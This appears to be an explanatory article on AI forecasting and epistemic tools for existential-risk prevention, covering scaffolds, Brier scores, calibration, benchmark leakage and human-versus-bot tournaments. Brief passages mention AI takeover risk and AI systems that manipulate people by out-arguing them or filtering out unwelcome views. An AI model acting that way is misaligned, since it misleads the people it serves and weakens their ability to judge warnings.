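# AI forecasting, fact-checking and philosophy tools for anticipating existential risks

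## What these tools are and how they might prevent a catastrophe

Epistemic tools are programs that help people find out what is true, what is likely or what matters ("epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief). Weather models and online encyclopedias already provide some of this help. Since about 2024, some researchers have argued that AI could provide far more, and that some of the added capacity should be used to anticipate existential risks. They mostly mean language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, answer questions in ordinary language and can use other software, such as web search.

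An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a loss, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions and finds unresolved disputes about whether a catastrophe depends on how things turn out or on how the prospects look beforehand, and about whether the thing lost is expected value (the worth of each possible future, weighted by its probability) or potential. This ambiguity is a problem for forecasters because, although extinction is definite, no judge could confirm on a given date that humanity's potential had just shrunk.

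### Forecasting, collective epistemics and philosophy

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, names three kinds of epistemic application that might help prevent a catastrophe.

Forecasting tools estimate how likely future events are. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care most about forecasts of new technologies and their strategic consequences, because a government that expects a development has time to prepare for it. They add that rivals often hold different expectations, which an AI system could bring closer together if its record were strong enough for both sides to trust it. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), sees even more value in conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs. A minister who learns that the chance of some disaster is 12% without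 a treaty and 4% with one, rather than just that it is 10% overall, has a reason to sign.

Collective epistemics means helping a whole society keep track of what is reliable. Tools for this check facts or test how truthful other AI systems are. On a Forethought podcast, Vaintrob suggested a system that grades pundits' statements and publishes their track records, but worried about how to get anyone to look at it. Misplaced trust can make a catastrophe harder to prevent, because two groups that would both lose from it can still fail to cooperate against it if each relies on sources that mislead it about the danger or the other group.

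AI for philosophy would help people reflect on their moral views, or work on hard philosophical questions directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope this would save humanity from "subtle but catastrophic moral errors". They also fear that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go badly wrong if they start from poor philosophical foundations. Finnveden's list of urgent questions includes which digital minds deserve moral consideration, how willing one should be to share power with many other people, and when to settle on a view for good rather than keep deliberating. Mistakes on such questions are harder to catch than bad forecasts, which come to light when the date passes. A society could mistreat some class of minds for centuries without any event revealing the error.

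These applications form one of the paper's three clusters. Coordination tools, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification, would help groups reach and keep agreements. Risk-targeted tools would address particular problems, for example by automating AI safety research or screening for dangerous viruses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say in a footnote that the scheme is not definitive, and Forethought has since revised it in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which keeps collective epistemics, moves forecasting into a group called "strategic awareness" alongside scenario planning and the analysis of public information, and adds personal decision aids. Philosophy no longer has its own heading. The closest tool is a "Socratic coach" among the decision aids, which is much less ambitious than a system that answers ethical questions.

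### Where the idea came from

These tools grew partly out of older research on human judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades scoring experts' predictions, and in the 2010s he and his colleagues ran tournaments that identified superforecasters, the participants whose predictions had proved among the most accurate. The hope was that governments and firms would also make a habit of stating probabilities and scoring their predictions.

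On the whole they did not. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden guesses that this is because the habits are useful, but not useful enough for an outsider who has them to beat an experienced professional who lacks them, and because professions change slowly. He expects institutions to adopt AI more easily. People already measure AI systems with numbers, so scoring an AI forecaster requires no change of culture, and institutions will eventually have many other reasons to bring AI in. This plausibly explains why an office might install an AI forecaster, but leaves open whether the person in charge would act on its forecasts.

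The AI version of the idea developed over about fifteen months. In January 2024, Finnveden published *Project ideas* and credited many of its proposals to the researcher Carl Shulman. In May, Benjamin Todd (2024) also thanked Shulman in *Project idea* and presented the subject as a business opportunity, arguing that an organisation that uses AI to improve decisions gets better as AI does. Finnveden's longer essay followed in August, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt refer readers to it for the epistemic part of their March 2025 paper. Practical work has been small so far. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes an event, held with the AI company Elicit, where about 40 people built nine projects in eight hours for a $10,000 prize pool.

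### From a warning to a disaster averted

A warning can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody sees the danger, the people who could do something about it believe the warning, they act, and the action works. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have a similar sequence (identify the challenges and the strategies, coordinate on the strategies, implement them), but these four steps are more useful here because they separate seeing the danger from being believed.

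The chance of preventing a catastrophe is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody sees the danger, a 30% chance that those in power then believe it, a 50% chance that they act once they believe it, and a 70% chance that the action works. The chance of prevention is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 9%. Perfect foresight would raise it only to 10.5%, while doubling the chance of belief would raise it to 19%. Better forecasting is therefore valuable where people fail to see dangers, but adds very little if they already see them and don't act.

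When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines began to stir in the spring of 1991, no one had ever monitored it, and there was no hazard map. Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 8, 1991* quotes a member of the scientific team who remembered "building the boat and rowing it at the same time" between 2 April and the second week of June. On 7 June the Philippine volcano agency warned that a large eruption could come within 24 hours and recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres. The main eruption came on 15 June. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), whose scientists worked alongside the Filipino team, officials and military commanders had carried out the evacuation plans 48 hours earlier, and the forecast saved more than 5,000 lives and $250 million in property. USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* puts the property savings alone at many times the combined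 cost of the forecasting and evacuations.

Luck also played a part. Live Science's *Pinatubo* reports that Hoblitt, one of the scientists, thought the volcano's activity rose steadily and at about the right pace for people to react. If it had erupted suddenly in April, the scientists would have had no instruments in place.

Scientists also saw the danger at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia six years earlier. The volcano started to throw out ash on 11 September 1985. According to the earth-science magazine Eos, Marta Calvache and her colleagues sent the Colombian congress a report warning that an eruption was likely within months or years. Geologists drew a map of where the mudflows would run. Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Contend Disaster Warning Often Is Ignored* reports that officials received the map on 7 October, that a newspaper printed it a couple of days later, and that it prompted no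 evacuation order. The volcano erupted on 13 November. According to USGS, mudflows took about two hours to reach the town of Armero, long enough for residents to walk to higher ground, and then killed 23,000 people there within minutes. Survivors complained that no one had warned them, although the map had been in the newspaper. A USGS volcanologist thought that residents who saw it may not have understood it.

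Part of the problem at Ruiz was that the authorities would not risk a false alarm. But that risk can be worth taking even when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a disaster that has probability p and would cost L. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking whenever p is greater than C/L. If the loss would be fifty times the cost of an evacuation, the threshold is 2%. But when an official evacuates at 2%, no disaster will follow 49 times out of 50, and the public will notice. For an existential risk, L is enormous and the threshold is tiny, so the warnings most worth heeding may be ones that nearly always look like false alarms afterwards.

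Finnveden argues for epistemic tools because he thinks that most of the risk of extinction, and most of the risk that AI systems seize power, comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want either outcome, so if they caused one, it would be because they had underestimated the danger. He writes that his own estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable and well-calibrated beliefs about it, though he presents this as a personal judgement. The weak point of the argument is the step from belief to action. Two companies or countries can both understand a danger and still race towards it because each fears what happens if the other gets there first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat that problem separately, which is why their paper includes a cluster of coordination tools.

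AI could also damage the chain. *Project ideas* describes AI systems that out-argue any human on behalf of whoever controls them, and personal assistants that screen out views their owners don't want to hear, at the owners' request, so that the owners never change their minds. Either would make people less likely to believe a true warning. People could also trust these tools too much and act confidently on a wrong forecast.

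Volcanoes are a misleading comparison in one respect, because a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects has no earlier instance to study and leaves nobody able to do better next time. Geologists could study evidence of Ruiz's past eruptions in the ground, and USGS notes that communities around the world learned from Armero afterwards.

### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a certain volcano erupts this year. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in comparable past cases. If the volcano has erupted in five of the last hundred years, the base rate is 5% a year. A forecaster would raise that figure on learning that ash had started to fall. Choosing which past cases to compare takes judgement, because volcanoes that are already producing ash have a much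 higher base rate than volcanoes in general.

A single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, so assessing a forecaster requires many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that, for example, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time and those they call 20% likely about 20% of the time. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

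The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Score the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have scored better by always saying 50%. The townsman who always says 30%, for an event that happens 30% of the time, averages 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A perfect forecaster, who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything else, scores 0.

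The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating q = p. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 90% or 50% gives 0.25. Because p(1 − p) varies between events, Brier scores from different sets of questions do not compare well. A score of 0.15 may be poor on easy questions and excellent on hard ones.

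A language model can produce a probability when asked, but developers usually build a scaffold, a program that runs the model through steps such as searching for news, looking up base rates, and making and combining several estimates. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters but finds their calibration inconsistent, and warns that base rates help least on some of the most important questions.

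## Producing a forecast with an AI system

Most scaffolds take a language model through the steps that a careful human forecaster would follow. Somebody writes a precise question, and the program splits it into smaller ones, searches for evidence, finds a base rate, estimates the probability several times, combines the estimates, adjusts the result and writes its reasons. Developers disagree about how to do almost every step, and simple systems skip some of them.

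The standard bots that Metaculus, a forecasting website, enters in its own tournaments for AI systems are among the simplest forecasting systems. Each bot searches the internet, puts a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, runs that prompt five times and submits a combination of the answers. The model has to answer as a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

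The company Cassi AI uses a process with more steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's program generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

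AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, is much better documented. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents (copies of a model that choose their own searches) work separately on the same question. A supervisor agent tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula then adjusts the probability. The team also measured how accuracy changed when they removed or replaced parts of the system, mostly using 498 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench.

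### Writing the question and splitting it up

Every question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding its answer. These are hard to get right. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament, at least one of them because an ambiguity left no clear answer.

Bots also misread well-written resolution criteria. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, a collection of 37 survey answers from the same tournament, one developer reports losing 90 points because nobody had told the bot to assume the event had not happened yet. Metaculus's standard prompt guards against this by stating that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied".

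AI can also write the questions. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, had an agent propose one to seven draft questions from each of 2,500 news articles and revenue forecasts, and ended up with 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. This helps with testing or training a forecaster, which takes far more questions than people want to write by hand.

A question with strict criteria may no longer match what the person wanted to know. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that traders on prediction markets, where people bet on events, exploit gaps between the written rules and their obvious intention. An AI system has no money at stake, so a user can ask it to answer the intended question, although nobody can score the answer without strict criteria.

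Splitting a question into parts makes the reasoning easier to check, but it can also produce a number that is much too low. Suppose a project succeeds only if five things go right, and each seems to have a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives 8%. But success at one step often makes the next more likely. For example, a drug that works attracts money and users. If the first step has a 60% chance and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the answer is 25%. Multiplying is valid only if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and a model that estimates each part separately may give probabilities that don't.

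### Searching for evidence

A language model has little information about events after its training data ends, so it needs to search. The method that uses less compute is to have the model write a few queries at once and then reason from the results. In agentic search, the model reads each result before choosing the next query, as a human researcher would.

Alur and colleagues found that agentic search worked better than queries written in advance. With the better of two search providers, their system's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 with three prewritten queries and 0.1140 with agentic search. With the weaker provider, the system scored 0.1217 using the prewritten queries, barely better than without search. This may explain why some earlier researchers concluded that searching does not help. Search made a much bigger difference in a small live test on 64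 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, later tested how search affects accuracy. He used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always guessing 50% scores 50. His system scored 4.6 points lower without search, and 3.8 points lower when five simultaneous queries replaced step-by-step search. Removing search lowered accuracy on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which tend to depend on news, but made no clear difference on questions about data series such as share prices. Simultaneous queries lowered the score by 9.2 points on the data series questions, but did no worse than step-by-step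 search on the market questions. Alur and colleagues' results therefore support agentic search on questions about politics or technology more strongly than Murphy's do.

The choice of search provider seems to matter less than Alur and colleagues' figures suggest. Metaculus ran eleven of its spring 2026 bots on the same model with different search arrangements, and no provider clearly led. The top two averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points per question, with margins of error several points wide.

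A system can also look up what other forecasters think. On questions that had a market price, giving that price to Alur and colleagues' agents improved their score from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better), while the price alone scored 0.096. Including the price therefore makes sense for anyone who only wants the best available forecast. But Alur and colleagues warn that a system can look good by repeating the market. It couldn't do this for most questions about existential risks, which have no large market to copy.

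### Finding a base rate

Developers differ over how closely a forecast should stick to its base rate. One developer in *Strategy Advice* calculates a base rate before the model sees any news and limits how far the model can depart from it. The developer calls this the most useful part of the system because it prevents "confident nonsense" when the model has no real information. Metaculus only prompts the model for the status quo outcome and leaves the rest to the model.

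The evidence for anchoring forecasts strictly to base rates is weak. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, among prizewinners in autumn 2025, bots that calculated base rates explicitly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In spring 2026, the correlation across 41 bots was 0.02, according to Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*. Murphy found that supplying base rates made almost no difference to his full system, which could find better data itself. It made the forecasts of a model without search much worse, because the rates described a whole class of questions rather than the specific question.

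A forecast can depend heavily on the comparison class, as an example from Alur and colleagues shows. In a test on past events, their system used only information available on 21 July 2024 to estimate the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, which implies roughly a 0.13% chance of it falling in any given week and more than a 99% chance of it surviving the month. The model's estimate was 97%, which Alur and colleagues present as too cautious. But 97% may have been sensible, because the Paris Olympics fell within that month and swimmers break records far more often at major meets than in ordinary weeks. The model's reasoning included this point.

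### Estimating repeatedly and combining the results

Two runs of the same system on the same question can produce very different forecasts, for instance if one misses a crucial article or uses the wrong base rate. Murphy's system gave widely varying answers when asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One run found that the site uses static maps rather than Google's, and rated it doubtful that anyone would redraw them in time.

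Averaging the forecasts from several runs gives a better Brier score than the runs get on average. Suppose one run gives 50% and another gives 90%. If the event happens, they score 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.25 and 0.81, which average 0.53, while the mean forecast scores 0.49. The improvement is 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more when the runs differ more. Alur and colleagues' score improved from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for the average of ten, and the median did equally well. In a separate test on 1,610 market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

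When Alur and colleagues had a model examine all ten forecasts and reason its way to a final one, it scored worse than the average, at 0.1168, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Having it pick the best of the ten was worse still. They improved on the average, scoring 0.1125, with a supervisor that looks for points on which the agents disagree, such as a fact or base rate, and runs new searches to settle them. The supervisor then revises the forecast and rates its confidence. The program accepts the revision only when that confidence is high and otherwise keeps the average.

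In Cassi's final step, a model analyses the other models' reasoning. This resembles the version that failed for Alur and colleagues, yet Cassi has the highest-ranked system on ForecastBench. An ability to run searches might explain the difference, but the Forecasting Research Institute's short description doesn't specify whether Cassi's last model has it.

Metaculus tested a different kind of averaging, across bots from different developers. On a scale where 0 means equal to a team of human professionals, the best bot alone scored −4.51 in spring 2026, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond about ten bots, then levelled off at around 50. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new member was weaker than the last, and the result is weak evidence of how a large team of equally good bots would do.

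Neither method removes a mistake that every predictor makes. One developer found that all of a bot's supposedly independent predictors had made the same silly assumption about the resolution criteria.

### Correcting the probability

Alur and colleagues think that language models hedge, giving 60% when the evidence supports 85%, probably because of how companies train them on human feedback. A standard statistical correction, Platt scaling, can push such forecasts away from 50%. It works on the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

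logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Here p is the original forecast and p′ is the corrected one. If a is greater than 1, forecasts move towards 0% or 100%, and if it is less than 1, they move towards 50%. The constant b shifts every forecast up or down, which would help if a system regularly overestimated how often things happen.

Alur and colleagues set a to √3, or about 1.73, and b to 0. They took a from an earlier theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, because fitting it to the benchmark could have made their results look better than they were. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.386. Multiplying the logit by 1.73 gives 2.40, which corresponds to odds of 11 to 1, or about 92%. By symmetry, 20% becomes 8%, and 50% stays the same.

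This change improves the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.007 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.64 to 0.84 if it doesn't. The correction therefore improves the average score only if events forecast at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time. It also pushes any forecast that starts on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction.

It worked well on ForecastBench:

| Version of AIA Forecaster | Brier score |
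|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One run with agentic search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs with a searching supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, corrected | 0.1076 |

A one-line formula improved the average about four times as much as the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues report the same 0.1076 for their complete system, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the formula is applied.

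Other developers have had mixed results. Metaculus reports in *AI Forecasting in 2026* that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025. But in its spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30, and several developers tried the method and abandoned it. Murphy found that moving forecasts towards 50% helped on one small set of questions, and that further calibration made little difference to his system on ForecastBench. He mostly used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's older o3. The right value of *a* probably depends on the model, in which case developers have to estimate it again after every upgrade.

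The correction is also risky for unlikely catastrophes. With a = 1.73, it lowers a 2% forecast to 0.12%. A formula tuned on everyday questions could therefore lead officials to call off an evacuation that a 2% risk would justify.

### Choosing and training the model

The model has been at least as important as the scaffold. In its spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, one of which did more reasoning before answering. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points per question with more reasoning and 4.6 in the standard version, where 0 is the average bot's score. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this happening in all eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs all answered the same questions, however, so they are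 not fully independent.

Scaffolds have begun to matter more now that most developers use strong models. Metaculus's best standard bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that scaffolds are still improving, but the last two results are both just outside the top tenth, so nearly all of the decline came in 2025. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

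It is harder to tell which parts of a scaffold improve its forecasts. Metaculus compared 33 features of developers' bots with their spring scores, and none was significantly correlated with score after correcting for the number of comparisons. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final prediction, followed by checking similar questions or markets and collecting text directly from web pages. Limiting how extreme a forecast can be showed no relationship with score, though it had looked valuable among the autumn winners. The data were also self-reported, and the developers who responded were much more likely than average to have won a prize.

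Some developers train the model's weights instead of adding more software around the model. They collect questions whose answers are already known, have the model forecast them as if it did not know the answers, and reward it according to how close each probability was to the outcome, for example by its Brier score. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because a sensible 90% forecast will look like a mistake one time in ten. Training therefore requires many questions, which is one reason to write them automatically.

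*AI Forecasting in 2026* reviews several attempts to train models to forecast. Foresight-32B, a small model from the company Lightning Rod Labs, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not trained on, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without the training. The company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), matching Gemini 3 Pro. According to Metaculus, such training brings cheap models close to the best ones but has not clearly put any ahead of them. Many of these results come from developers' own tests on past questions, so they are weaker evidence than results from a live tournament.

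### The chance of halving colds by 2040

Alexander tried the whole procedure in 2026. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

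The forecast also included reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines has failed. The project expected to need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market, and its budget of less than $500 million was probably too small. Many people would not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness. The United States does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that they had been halved.

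An explanation like this lets the reader check the facts and see what the forecast depends on. The last reason, for example, only lowers the chance that anyone could *verify* that colds had halved, so someone who cares about the colds themselves should probably use a number above 7%. The model produced these reasons as text alongside the number, and they do not prove that the number came from them.

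Alexander then ran the question through a rival system, from the company Preseen, which produced a probability of 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. For instance, the forecast could have depended on whether the question meant halving the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year.

Because the forecasts agree, a wild error by a single system looks less likely. But forecasters who rely on the same facts and the same history can agree and all be wrong. A forecast that starts from 50 years of failed vaccines will be low, and it will be too low if the next 14 years are unlike the last 50. According to the forecast from FutureSearch's system, halving colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If the other two forecasters also assumed there would be no such acceleration,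 their agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right.

Waiting until 2040 would not show whether 7% was the right forecast either. If colds have not halved by then, that outcome will fit a forecast of 1% or 20% about as well.

Alexander did not always accept agreement between the two systems as evidence. He asked both about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause in which his own movement had invested a lot of money and effort. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that AI forecasters are not good at this kind of question, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views. His reason may be sound, but it also applies to the forecasts about colds, since nobody has yet been able to score these systems on forecasts 14 years ahead.

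## Testing whether an AI forecaster is accurate

Short-range forecasts are much easier to check. An AI system can make hundreds of forecasts about the next few months, and evaluators can soon compare them with what happened. The simplest fair test is to give the system and good human forecasters the same questions on the same day, while the answers are still unknown. The main drawback is the wait for results, because developers release new models every few months and a system may be out of date by the time its test ends.

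### What makes a test fair

AI forecasters need to be compared with people who are good at forecasting and who tried. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and AI systems, one of Metaculus's standard bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, but most entrants skip many of the questions. According to Metaculus, the bot also came 33rd, in the bottom half, when compared with only the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

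A test also needs enough questions to separate skill from luck. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. When Metaculus compared bots with professionals on 99 questions in spring 2026, the margin was about 3.6 points either way (on a scale explained below). Halving that to 1.8 points would have taken about 400 questions.

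Even 400 questions may be worth far fewer independent ones if their answers depend on the same event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024. A system should allow for either candidate winning the presidential election, but one that treated a particular candidate's victory as certain, and guessed right, could score very well on dozens of questions at once. When many systems compete, the leader may well be one that gambled this way and guessed right. The winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to choosing answers that raised the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, because a system that gambles is unlikely to guess right in all of them.

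The scoring rule also matters, especially to anyone worried about disasters. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

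Systems can also get hidden help by looking up human forecasters' predictions, as Alur and colleagues warned. Paleka and colleagues propose openly giving every entrant the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each one improves on it.

### How tests on past events leak the answer

Developers often run a backtest to avoid waiting for outcomes. They restrict a system to information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. This takes hours instead of months, but the answers can leak to the system in several ways.

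The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could include it because she had died, which settled the answer as no. A yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A system that has the test date can therefore deduce that the answer is no without any information about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues built in 2024 had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another dataset.

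Some developers have a model write questions from old news articles, which causes a different problem. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a question's details can give away its answer. One such dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers, which are simple programs that pick up patterns, answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

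Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it only became famous during the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, a current search engine ranked them, so the ranking could reflect later events. Other pages show an old date but contain newer text.

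A model's training data may also extend past the cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information on any meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this might have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

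Testers can reduce leaks by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now, searching an archive of pages saved at the time, and using events from after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any published result. Leaks probably do less harm when a developer compares two versions of one system, since both may benefit. The exception is when only one version can search, because the other can't find the leaked pages. Because Alur and colleagues tested search live, their result is more persuasive than a sample of 64 questions would suggest.

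### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute built to avoid leaks altogether. The benchmark contains only questions about the future, and a program releases a new set every two weeks. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The program generates the rest from databases using fixed templates, asking, for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due.

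For comparison, superforecasters answered 200 of the questions in July 2024. They were clearly more accurate than the best model of the time, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about as accurate as the median forecast from members of the public.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with too few questions can also give a high p-value when there is a real difference, so these results do not prove equal accuracy. The institute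 considers them more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute regards as the better test of human-like judgement. AI systems had caught up in May on the database questions, which suit computers well because they involve looking up data and calculating, for example, how often a series rises by 10%. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard for the database questions.

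### Bots against professionals in FutureEval

Metaculus compares bots with people directly in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, it gave a random sample of the bots' questions to ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes at the end of those three days and could not see the professionals' forecasts or discussion. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their scores on other questions, so that none could make the team through luck on the shared ones.

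On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the head-to-head score is:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses each side's probability that it wouldn't. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47. The bots gain more if the event doesn't happen than they lose if it does because the professionals were more confident that it would. If the true chance is 75%, the bots will average about −5 on questions like this, so over many questions the better forecaster comes out ahead.

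*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six comparisons. The last column below converts each score into the probability the bots would typically have assigned to the correct answer when the professionals assigned it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of a professional 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
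| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too big to be luck, though the further gain in the summer could easily be (p = 0.784). Neither 2026 result shows that the two sides are exactly equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a wider margin, of roughly six points either way, so the professionals could still have had a real but modest lead.

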